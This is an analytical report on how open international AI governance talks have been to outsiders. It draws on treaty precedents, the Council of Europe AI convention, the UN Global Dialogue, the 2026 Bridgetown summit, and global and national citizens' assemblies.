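| Landmine ban | Campaign coalition, plus individuals on state delegations | Speak; the individuals could propose text for their governments | 11 months from Canada's invitation | United States, China, Russia |
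| Disability rights convention | 12 NGOs and a human rights institution in the drafting group | Propose text, and join the consensus on the first draft | 5 years from the creation of the committee | United States (signed only) |
| Escazú Agreement | Elected representatives of the public | Speak; at later meetings, propose text | A little over 3 years from the invitation to the public | Brazil and Colombia were still only signatories in 2024 |
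| ILO Convention 193 | Employer and worker delegates | Vote | About 1 year from the decision to develop a convention | Too early to tell |

Talks that gave outsiders more rights were not generally slower. Talks at the ILO, where outsiders vote, took about a year, while the disability convention took five years, though its drafting group needed only ten days. Speed seems to depend more on having a deadline and a way to decide without unanimity. The ILO has a standing conference and a century of practice, so a new AI organisation could not realistically expect to finish in a year.

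### How open are international organisations in general?

Four well-known cases are weak evidence of how often states admit outsiders. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues built a much broader dataset for *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (2014). They drew a random sample of 50 intergovernmental organisations from a list of 182, balanced by subject and region, and coded the formal rules from 1950 to 2010 of 298 bodies inside them, such as councils, committees and secretariats.

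They scored each arrangement for admitting outsiders on four features. Depth runs from 0 for no access, through watching a meeting (1) and making a statement (3), to voting or lodging a legal complaint (4). Range, also on a scale up to 4, measures how many kinds of outsider qualify. They added depth and range, then weighted the sum by whether access was permanent and how firmly the rules protected it:

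access = average over a body's arrangements of (depth + range) × permanence × codification

Permanence has a weight of 1 for a standing right and 0.5 for access by invitation. Codification has a weight of 1.5 for a right in a treaty, 1 for a right in secondary rules and 0.5 for a decision by officials. For example, the UN's Economic and Social Council lets accredited NGOs make statements. That arrangement has a depth of 3, a range of 2 and a weight of 1 for both permanence and codification, which gives a score of 5. Two weaker arrangements bring the council's average down to 2.4. The average for all bodies in 2010 was about 0.8.

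Outsiders' access was low until 1990 and then rose strongly and continuously. About three-quarters of the increase came from existing bodies changing their rules, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to open an established forum. The rest came from new bodies that were open from the start. In 2010, 86 bodies were still entirely closed, and only 32 offered the deepest access.

Outsiders' access varied widely by subject. In 2010, human rights bodies were by far the most open, and finance and security bodies the least. Security bodies still gave significantly less access in a statistical model that controlled for other features, including how democratic the member states were. That gap shrank by nearly half after 1990.

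Outsiders' access also depended on the stage of the work. They had the most access to bodies that monitor and enforce rules, where they can report violations that governments would rather hide. They had the least access to bodies that make decisions. Many of those opened up after 1990, but the access they gave tended to be shallow. Adopting a treaty text is a decision, so campaigners who hope to be present for the final bargaining are asking for access where states have been least willing to give it.

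Organisations with more democratic members were also more open. This was the strongest positive influence in the model, so an AI treaty that includes both democracies and autocracies will probably be less open than one among democracies. Organisations that do technically complex work were no more likely to admit outsiders, and Tallberg and colleagues suggest that such organisations may create their own expert committees instead. The complexity of AI is therefore a weak reason to expect states to open the talks.

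The dataset leaves out informal access, counts companies together with charities and unions, and covers only permanent organisations, so it omits one-off conferences like Oslo. It also measures who could take part, not whether they changed anything. Tallberg and colleagues warn against assuming that more access means more influence.

### Did openness cause the successes?

All four cases ended in an adopted treaty, which is part of the reason people write about them. Successes alone can't show whether openness helps, because failed talks may have been just as open. Campaigners also attend the talks on autonomous weapons, which have so far produced only an agreement to continue. Tallberg and colleagues found a similar bias in earlier research on why organisations open up. Scholars had studied the UN, the EU and the large economic bodies, and their explanation fit the broader sample poorly.

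The landmine talks of 1995 and 1997 allow a rough comparison. According to Velin, Australia was the first state to put an NGO representative on its delegation, in the 1995 talks, which required consensus and produced only modest limits. At the Oslo talks in 1997, campaigners had somewhat more access, but other conditions had changed far more. Russia, China and India, which had been central to the earlier talks, did not take part fully. Most of the remaining states already wanted a ban, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The coalition of states and the voting rule probably contributed more to the resulting ban than the seats given to campaigners.

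The campaigners still mattered, because they helped to build the coalition. Global Rift recounts that the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which gave them the 1997 Peace Prize, called the treaty "to a considerable extent a result of their important work". Much of that work was persuading governments at home, well before the Oslo talks. This suggests that AI campaigners should spend at least as much effort on persuading national governments as on getting accredited to the talks.

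The other treaties had favourable conditions as well. The disability convention deals mainly with how each state treats people on its own territory, so a government that joins does not fall behind a rival that stays out. Escazú is about public participation, so governments would have looked absurd negotiating it in private. The ILO's members accept votes for employers and workers as a condition of membership. Outsiders may still have made a difference, but these conditions make it impossible to measure their separate effect from these cases. A proper test would compare similar talks with and without outsiders and then follow the treaties for years, but the dataset on access does not record how treaties turned out.

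### What could carry over to AI

The disability working group is the easiest model to copy. States could reserve a fixed share of seats for outsiders in a group that writes the first draft, and keep every later decision for themselves. This needs no change in the law of treaties, takes little time, and has already worked with China, India and Russia taking part. The difficulty is choosing who gets the seats. Disabled people already had international organisations that could credibly speak for them, but people at risk from AI have no equivalent because they include nearly everyone.

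Elections on the Escazú model could give an AI treaty a few representatives with a public mandate. However, a register of volunteers would attract people who already feel strongly about AI, and organised groups could flood a global register with supporters much more easily than a regional one. The representatives would also need a budget, because if they had to pay their own fares, only people who could afford to go would take the role.

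A government can also put an independent researcher or a campaigner on its own delegation without asking anyone's permission. The Oslo talks suggest that such people can influence the wording more directly than observers can. But they give up some independence, because they negotiate on instructions and the government can remove them if they become inconvenient.

The ILO's system of giving votes to employers and workers is harder to transfer to AI, because it depends on two organised sides whose interests the treaty has to balance. AI developers could take the place of employers, but nobody could represent the whole population the way unions represent workers, and the developers would be voting on limits to their own products. The tobacco treaty, by contrast, requires governments to protect health policy from the industry. The ILO structure suits the use of AI at work, where unions and employers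 already exist, and Convention 193 shows that it can produce binding rules there, but it is poorly suited to limiting the training of frontier AI.

Whether the landmine strategy of going ahead without the reluctant powers works depends even more on what the treaty covers. Clearing a minefield makes people nearby safer whatever the United States or Russia does, but a treaty limiting frontier AI protects its members much less if the leading developers are in countries that stay outside. The Oslo negotiators also had an unusually simple aim, a complete ban on one familiar weapon, while an AI treaty would have to define a technology that keeps changing.

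Security is likely to be the hardest obstacle to openness. The record since 1950 suggests that governments will keep most outsiders away from decisions about frontier AI if they treat it as a military matter. But some parts of a treaty can be more open than others. Tallberg and colleagues found that openness varied about as much within organisations as between them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for example, created both a human rights office and a military forum in the early 1990s. The office was very open from the start, while the forum had only recently begun to offer limited access. An AI treaty could likewise give the public seats in the body that drafts general duties or hears complaints, while restricting access to sessions on chip inventories or the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained system.

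## How open have the international talks on AI been so far?

Governments have held two main sets of talks on general rules for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced a binding treaty, but only governments could join the group that drafted it. The United Nations collected views from companies, campaigners and individuals for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the Dialogue is not drafting a treaty.

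### Preparing the Council of Europe treaty

The treaty is a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no new rights, but requires its parties to apply their existing obligations on those three subjects to AI. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, written for the research project ENSURED, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the talks from documents and seven interviews. The interviews included only one civil society representative and one private sector representative, so the account relies heavily on officials.

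Outsiders had wide access to the Council of Europe's talks on AI while the form of the agreement was still open. In September 2019 the Council set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. Member states made the decisions, but civil society groups, academics and companies could speak, send written comments and join working groups. The committee recommended a binding treaty in December 2020. A consultation the next spring drew 260 responses. Respondents broadly supported a binding treaty but disagreed over whether to regulate companies directly and how strong enforcement should be.

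A new committee took over in January 2022, and in June the Council's ministers gave it a mandate to negotiate. According to the Council of Europe, the 46 member states drafted the treaty with 11 other governments, the EU and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. The 11 included the United States, Canada, Japan, Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru. China, India and Russia were absent. An organisation without observer status could join only if every member state agreed. Hoxtell thinks this rule probably limited how many organisations took part.

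### Who closed the drafting group, and why

The 68 representatives could attend the new committee's plenary sessions, but states wrote the text in a smaller drafting group that excluded them. The United Kingdom, the United States and some EU countries pushed for the exclusion. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, at first favoured including civil society but later conceded. In Hoxtell's view, the decision went against the committee's own terms of reference, which required meaningful participation by civil society.

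Governments' reasons were that they wanted to finish quickly and that they wanted delegates to speak frankly after leaks of countries' positions had complicated the talks. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since delegates will be slower to make offers they expect to read about in the press. The need for speed is a weaker reason, because governments had caused some of the hurry themselves. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU countries agreed on negotiating instructions in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

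Observers could still see and comment on drafts that the committee circulated, but they had little time to do so. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so organisations could not show them to their members for comment. Civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them. The general public could read drafts in February and July 2023. Outsiders thus had the right to attend, speak and see some drafts, but they had less access than during the preparatory work. This matches Tallberg and colleagues' finding that, across international organisations, the bodies that take decisions are the least open.

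### The compromises on companies and national security

Negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them by default, with a right for each party to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf, and wanted parties to opt in to anything more. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration had little power over private companies without new legislation. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position, which largely prevailed.

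The EU did win one condition, that every party must address the risks created by companies' use of AI and declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's own obligations to companies or take other suitable measures. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the declarations made so far, which already differ. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, a law that already regulates companies. The Council of Europe's statement that the treaty covers the private sector is therefore fair, and so is Hoxtell's description of most private activity as exempt from its detailed obligations.

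The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI. US officials argued that governments that disrespect human rights would then be unable to join without accepting limits on those uses. But EU countries regard national security as their own responsibility and had already kept it out of the AI Act, so the Commission had no authority to include it. The United States eventually accepted an exemption.

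The table compares what civil society groups asked for with what governments agreed, drawing on Hoxtell and the Council of Europe.

| Civil society's request | Final text |
| --- | --- |
| Cover private companies fully | Full coverage only of companies acting for public authorities; each party chooses how to address the rest |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Exempt, but states must respect international law and democratic institutions |
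| Clear obligations from the research stage onwards | Research and development exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Ban unacceptable uses | Authorities may introduce bans or moratoria |
| Assess effects on human rights | Parties must assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

### Did the concessions win wider support?

Germany, France, Spain, several other EU countries and the Commission supported the flexible text, arguing that a treaty many countries could join was better than an ambitious one with few members. They could accept looser terms because the AI Act would bind them to stricter rules anyway. US negotiators insisted that they could sign only if each party could decide how the treaty applied to companies, and the United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024.

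By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen Council members had signed for themselves and the EU had signed for its 27 member states, so only four of the Council's 46 members were not covered. Five of the 11 other governments in the talks had also signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. This is a broad group for a regional organisation, and Hoxtell accepts that flexibility helped to attract it.

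However, only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council member states. The EU is not a Council member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. At least four ratifications were still missing more than two years after the treaty opened for signature.

The US signature also does little to justify the concessions, because Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. If that is right, the other countries narrowed the treaty for a government that will not be bound by it. The negotiators of the landmine ban refused a similar trade in Oslo. The concessions may still have helped to keep the support of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which wanted the same flexibility, but those countries have not ratified the treaty either.

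There is less evidence for closing the drafting group than for using flexible wording. Flexible wording gave some governments a reason to sign, but Hoxtell gives no indication that any government signed because civil society was excluded from the drafting. Governments' positions on companies and security came mainly from domestic law and politics. A drafting group with a few seats for outsiders, like the one for the disability convention, might well have reached the same compromises.

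Outsiders will have another chance to gain access when the treaty enters into force and its parties begin meeting regularly to review how governments apply it. Only government representatives will be members, but the treaty provides for cooperation with other groups, including through public hearings. According to a European Union (EU) decision, the parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months. The EU will seek 27 votes, one for each of its countries. If the treaty started with the minimum of five parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. Groups that want to speak at these meetings or see documents should therefore start by persuading the Commission and EU governments.

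### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN process is far more open to countries. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A treaty would be global only if many of these countries joined, so the talks are useful for giving their officials some experience of the subject, even without a text to negotiate.

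Six months of consultations preceded the meeting. Governments, companies, civil society and individuals from every UN region sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). The programme covered the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. Anyone with an internet connection could watch sessions live.

The UN credits the submissions with giving the process "broad and diverse perspectives", but does not explain which proposals the organisers accepted or why they rejected others. The consultation may have had limited influence on the format. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies noted that the draft agenda and structure were already public, and so proposed only changes that would fit within them. The questionnaire asked which themes mattered most, what would make the meeting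 a success and whose voices were missing. These questions can help organisers plan an event, but they do not invite comments on a proposed rule.

Under the arrangements for the Dialogue's launch meeting in September 2025, speakers from outside government took their turns among the states, according to the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025). This was more generous than the tobacco treaty's rule that observers speak last. Individual delegations had three minutes, enough to state a position but not to negotiate, before the microphone cut off automatically.

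Civil society and academics took part in the Geneva meeting alongside political leaders and officials, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). But Davies, writing before the meeting, named four barriers for civil society groups from developing countries: funding, visas, late notice of agendas and unequal access to the places where participants network. Davies did not estimate how many people these barriers would keep away. Late agendas probably do most harm to small organisations, which need time to raise travel money and cannot keep staff in Geneva. People watching a livestream can follow the speeches, but they cannot reply or talk to delegates in the corridor.

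Davies also asked the UN to track how public contributions shaped the discussions and to tell contributors the result. Doing so would cost little compared with running the consultation and would meet part of Schmidt's test of throughput legitimacy.

The Dialogue is meant to let participants exchange good practice and develop common approaches, according to UN News (2025). It does not negotiate obligations. At the Geneva meeting, Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also announced several initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI. The UN AI Panel presented its preliminary report. None of this binds governments, and neither would a summary by the co-chairs, because it would be their own account of the discussion and not a text that states have adopted. The next session will take place in New York in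 May 2027.

This lack of legal force helps to explain the openness, because governments risk little by letting a campaigner speak at a meeting that cannot commit them to anything. The Geneva meeting is therefore poor evidence that the same governments would let the same people into treaty talks.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked UN member states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. It would also support countries that could not otherwise carry out these measures.

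Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own national safety systems. It is not a call for a framework convention, which would be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said three days before the summit, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). To turn the proposal into a treaty, states would first have to agree on a negotiating mandate.

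Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, but the Council of Europe took almost two years from mandate to adoption with a much smaller and more like-minded group. Governments can agree on a non-binding text faster because they have less to lose by accepting it, but independent oversight is likely to be contentious even in one. The campaign also needs a new leader. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and states had not chosen a successor when he spoke, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026).

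The UN had expected about 150 participants at the summit, in person and online. More than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society took part, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. Organisers had left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome, but the summit did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua reports that participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI systems need.

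Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off a company's AI models in an emergency, and to make this a condition of buying them. A small country could demand this in a contract, but would have far more bargaining power if many countries demanded it together.

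Some governments had already gone further than Guterres's request. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Norway and Finland had started the call, and 32 states supported it by the eve of the summit. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said afterwards that the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. President Emmanuel Macron of France told participants by video that AI companies should have to accept the principles of a separate French-led call before selling in a market. The United States sees no need for global controls, while China is open to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

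### Being heard and changing a text

Showing that a group changed the wording of a text is much harder than showing that negotiators knew its view. Governments may already have wanted the same wording, and confidential drafts make it difficult to check when a phrase appeared and who proposed it.

Civil society groups can reasonably claim to have influenced the Council of Europe treaty. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement to assess risks to human rights, the wording on international law in the national security exemption, and language on environmental effects in the explanatory report, which courts can consult when they interpret the treaty. The civil society interviewee described these gains, and a government participant separately agreed that such groups had influenced the text, which makes the claim more credible. But the EU openly supported the environmental language, so the groups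 may have succeeded on that point because a powerful delegation agreed with them.

How often participants spoke in the Council of Europe talks was a poor measure of their influence. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM said little because they realised early on that the treaty would suit them, and their attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. The United States had no vote, but it and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. Other governments narrowed the treaty because they wanted the United States to sign it. Civil society groups had no comparable leverage, so they depended on persuading participants who had it.

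Outsiders may have more influence before there is a text. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, proposed an international panel on AI to a UN advisory body that was preparing a report on AI governance. Hickok and colleagues, who work at the centre, believe that its proposal informed the report, which helped bring about the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. They are judging their own organisation's work, and the advisory body may have heard the same idea from others. Still, the disability convention also suggests that outsiders do best before governments start bargaining, so groups that care about the Bridgetown framework should propose wording before states start drafting it.

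## How could citizens from many countries deliberate on an AI treaty?

France and the United Kingdom have both held national citizens' assemblies on climate policy. A global assembly on an AI treaty would be harder to run because there is no list of the world's population from which to draw members, the members would not share a language, and there is no world government to commission the assembly or respond to its recommendations.

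### How a worldwide assembly works

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, a 100-person assembly that civil society groups ran online in late 2021. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using surveys, 48 interviews and observation of the meetings. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluators were not complete outsiders, but they describe its failures in detail.

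The organisers began by using software to pick 100 points on the map at random, with more populated areas more likely to be chosen. They then looked for a local organisation near each point to act as "community host". The host recruited four to six possible members from within 200 kilometres, ideally by knocking on doors or stopping people in the street.

This gave a pool of 675 people. A second lottery selected one person from each point so that the group would resemble the world's population in gender, age, education and opinion on climate change. The group came close to the targets. Half the members were women, and about a third had never attended school or had left before the age of 12.

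The selection was not fully random. Pandemic lockdowns kept hosts from knocking on doors in many places, and one host in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Some hosts recruited friends or colleagues, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. An AI assembly would have the same difficulty in China, which would hold about as many seats as India and far more than any other country.

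Members then began a learning phase, in which they received an information booklet and watched recorded talks by scientists, lawyers, activists and others. A committee of nine experts advised on the assembly's question, the speakers and the booklet. Members could question experts in a full session only once, and many came to see the assembly as a class, with the facilitators as teachers. This is a weakness if the aim is deliberation, because pupils are less likely than jurors to challenge the evidence.

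Most discussion took place in groups of four to six. A facilitator made sure that everyone had a turn, and a notetaker recorded what they said. English was the common language, so each member's host interpreted live or found someone who could. Groups met at different times to suit their time zones, usually in the late afternoon or evening. Members received pay and free mobile data, but taking part could still be a burden. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

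Editors then combined the groups' notes into a draft, which the members amended and approved by majority vote. According to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide, 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end, and a team of more than 50 people supported them. The deliberations took 68 hours over about 12 weeks.

### Seats for people instead of states

Suppose an assembly on an AI treaty also had 100 seats. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each seat would represent about 82 million of them. The number of seats a country could expect is its population divided by 82 million.

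| Country | Population | Expected seats out of 100 | Votes in the UN General Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1.46 billion | About 18 | 1 |
| United States | 347 million | About 4 | 1 |
| Barbados | 0.28 million | 0.003, or a 0.3 per cent chance of one | 1 |

Barbados, which hosted the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, would get a seat in only about one in 300 such assemblies. In the General Assembly, its vote counts as much as India's, although India has more than 5,000 times as many people. Allocating seats by population treats individuals equally but leaves most countries out. Every country is included when each state has one vote, but people in small countries then have far more weight.

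Random selection also distorts representation. In the 2021 lottery, Singapore got a seat, but Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, which each have far more people, got none. The Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, were also left out. Governments could easily dismiss recommendations from an assembly that included none of their citizens.

Organisers can adjust the odds of selection. For a successor assembly in early 2026, the organisers set maximum quotas for countries and regions, required at least 60 countries among 105 members and slightly favoured countries most vulnerable to climate change, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. Deciding which countries deserve extra seats would be harder for an assembly on AI, because countries with many jobs at risk, countries that build the chips and countries with no AI industry could all make a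 case.

An assembly of this size is also a crude measure of world opinion. If a random sample has n members and opinion is evenly split, the usual margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

By that formula, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 members and about 3 for 1,000. If 60 out of 100 members backed a treaty clause, support among the world's population could plausibly be from 50 to 70 per cent if everyone had gone through the same learning and discussion. The Global Assembly's organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, according to *The Core Assembly*. But a larger assembly would not reduce bias in who agrees to take part, which the formula ignores, and its 40 or so Americans would be too few to estimate opinion in the United States reliably. An assembly is more useful for finding out which arguments and conditions people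 accept after thinking about them than for measuring public support.

### What the Global Assembly achieved

The members approved an interim declaration on 30 October 2021 and presented it two days later at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They approved the final version on 18 December. Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021) is general. It calls, for example, for climate education in schools and for support for poorer countries and people during the energy transition. Few governments would object to either in principle, and neither would help a delegate choose between two versions of a treaty clause.

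In the evaluators' survey of assembly members, 97 per cent found the experience quite or very valuable. The share who said they understood other people's perspectives and concerns "very much" rose from 28 to 60 per cent, according to Mellier and Wilson's *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023). Members became more pessimistic after watching COP26, which Mellier and Wilson attribute to disappointment with its outcome.

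The assembly's effect on the negotiators is much harder to find. The UN Secretary-General endorsed it, and its representatives appeared at five events in the area open only to accredited participants. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. Mellier and Wilson, who helped to organise it, also think its effect on institutions was probably limited.

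The evaluation suggests several reasons, most of which an AI assembly could avoid. No official body had agreed in advance to consider the recommendations. The text was ready only as the conference began, which left no time to promote it. The organisers knew a lot about public participation but much less about climate diplomacy. They also asked how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way", which was bound to produce broad answers. The expert committee had wanted a broad question because it thought citizens could offer moral guidance but not detailed policy.

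Curato and colleagues suggest choosing an item that is under negotiation and where ordinary people's moral judgement carries weight. For an AI treaty, the question might be whether a company should need international permission to train a system above a certain size, and who should be able to refuse it. Members could say what risks would justify a refusal without settling the technical threshold.

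### World Wide Views

World Wide Views on Climate and Energy involved far more people for far less time. On 6 June 2015, about 10,000 people in 76 countries spent a day at meetings in their own countries, according to World Wide Views Alliance's *World wide views on climate and energy* (2015). The German meeting had just over 70 randomly selected participants, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Citizen Consultation "World Wide Views on Climate and Energy"* (2017). Every meeting used the same information and agenda, so results could be compared across countries. Organisers had to translate the written material but needed no live interpretation between countries.

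In exchange, participants gave up control over the content. They discussed the issues and then voted on 34 questions that the organisers had written, according to Bonn Sustainability Portal's *UNFCCC*. Some 63 per cent wanted the coming Paris conference to do "whatever it takes" to keep warming below 2°C, but *Global citizens 'very concerned' about climate* (2015) reports that less than half supported a carbon tax. Even so, a negotiator could learn that participants supported the goal much more firmly than one of the main ways of reaching it.

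World Wide Views also had better access to the negotiators. The secretariat of the UN climate convention helped initiate it, and IISD reported that delegates meeting in Bonn received the results on 20 October 2015, a few weeks before the Paris conference. The delegates may not have acted on them, however. The Paris Agreement includes the 2°C goal, but governments had already adopted that goal in 2010, so its inclusion does not show that the citizens influenced the text.

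### What citizens have concluded about AI

In the most detailed recent example, 40 people met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The makeup of an assembly chosen by lottery depends on who replies. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who were sent a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, or 2.5 per cent, were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers drew the 40 members from those 177. These volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the respondents as a whole, so the organisers gave some types of people a higher chance in the final draw. This corrected the difference in education and part of the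 difference in politics. No weighting could correct for a general interest in public affairs, and the members voted more regularly than most people.

The members heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". On average, they said the assembly had left them with a more favourable view of AI. The change was statistically significant, but there was no comparison group.

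These proposals are far more specific than the climate declaration, but they are almost entirely about Switzerland. In the earlier questionnaire, 31 per cent wanted the Swiss government to have the main responsibility for governing AI, and only 7 per cent chose international organisations. Sixty-three per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, but none of the 20 proposals would restrict the development of the most powerful systems. An assembly with a national agenda may never address the questions a treaty has to answer.

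In a Stanford forum, representative samples of people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants had a positive outlook but wanted control, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing. They also used AI tools more after the forum. Each country deliberated separately, so participants did not have to persuade people from other countries.

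In both cases, people felt warmer towards AI or used it more after deliberating. Better information may have dispelled unfounded fears, organisers who work on AI may have presented it favourably, or people may simply have become used to it. Deliberation won't necessarily make the public more cautious about AI, and campaigners for a strict treaty may not always like the results.

Participants in a 2023 online exercise responded to short statements, and the results give some idea of where agreement would break down. In a worldwide round on priorities, 307 of 389 statements reached at least 70 per cent agreement, according to vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*. When a group of young people considered how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of 51 statements did. Citizens would probably agree on a treaty's opening principles about as easily as diplomats do, but they may find it harder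 to agree on rules that would affect countries differently.

None of the deliberations described here brought people from many countries together to work out what an AI treaty should contain. A plan for a new permanent Global Citizens' Assembly would have come closer. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, expected it to begin work on AI in early 2026, but the assembly that met that winter discussed food and climate instead.

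Campaigners are asking for a "citizens' track", a standing link between public deliberations on AI and international meetings. They published a white paper as the UN's Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026 (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). They also held a workshop in Geneva on connecting the track to the Dialogue and to the AI summit due there in 2027 (Davies, *Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, 2026). At a preparatory meeting in March, some supporters worried that the track would reach only people with time and money, and others that the word "citizen" excludes refugees and immigrants (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026).

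### Depth, reach and cost

Organisers have limited budgets, so they usually must choose between a long discussion for a few people and a short one for many. The table compares five designs they have already tried. "Depth" means how long people deliberated and whether they wrote their own conclusions.

| Design | Depth | Reach | What drives the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worldwide assembly (Global Assembly, 2021) | 68 hours; members wrote the text | 100 people in 49 countries and territories | An interpreter and a local host for almost every member |
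| National meetings on one day (World Wide Views, 2015) | One day; votes on set questions | About 10,000 people in 76 countries | Venues and staff in every country |
| One regional assembly (Switzerland, 2025) | Four days; members wrote the proposals | 40 people in one language region | One venue and one team |
| Online voting on statements (Recursive Public, 2023) | Brief reactions, with little discussion | Potentially very large, but limited to people online | Software and moderation |
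| Self-organised community assemblies (beside the Global Assembly, 2021) | Depends on the local organiser | 1,300 people in at least 41 countries | Little for the centre, much for volunteers |

A worldwide assembly probably costs the most per person, but it is the only design in the table that brings people from different countries together for long enough to change one another's minds. The community assemblies used the same learning materials and cost much less, but because anyone could join, their conclusions are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

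Some of these designs would work well together. A worldwide assembly could write three or four options for a treaty clause, and national meetings could then vote on them in a single day. Citizens would set the questions instead of organisers, and each government would learn what a sample of its own people thought.

### The case for local assemblies

Some advocates of citizens' assemblies think worldwide ones are a mistake. *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) argues that nobody at world level has the power to act on what citizens recommend, that global institutions mostly publish non-binding principles, and that global assemblies give them advice too broad to put into practice. Verhulst and Chwalisz doubt, for example, that the 2021 climate declaration had any concrete effect beyond the experience of those who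 took part. They would spend the money on local and regional assemblies, where people know how AI affects their own hospitals and schools and can see what the authorities do with their advice.

Patel and Wilson argue the opposite, though not in reply to them. They say that a handful of companies and governments shape AI for the whole world, while national rules mostly respond to harm after it has happened. A city that can decide whether its schools use a chatbot still has no say over how a company on another continent trains the next one.

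Patel and Wilson are right about where the decisions are made, but a worldwide assembly does not gain power just because the problem is worldwide. They also cite more than 200 climate assemblies as evidence that deliberation leads to more ambitious policy. Since the first worldwide assembly met only in 2021, nearly all of those must have been national or local, so they better support Verhulst and Chwalisz's argument. Both pairs also have a stake in the answer. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies tied to existing institutions, and Patel and Wilson work on the global assembly.

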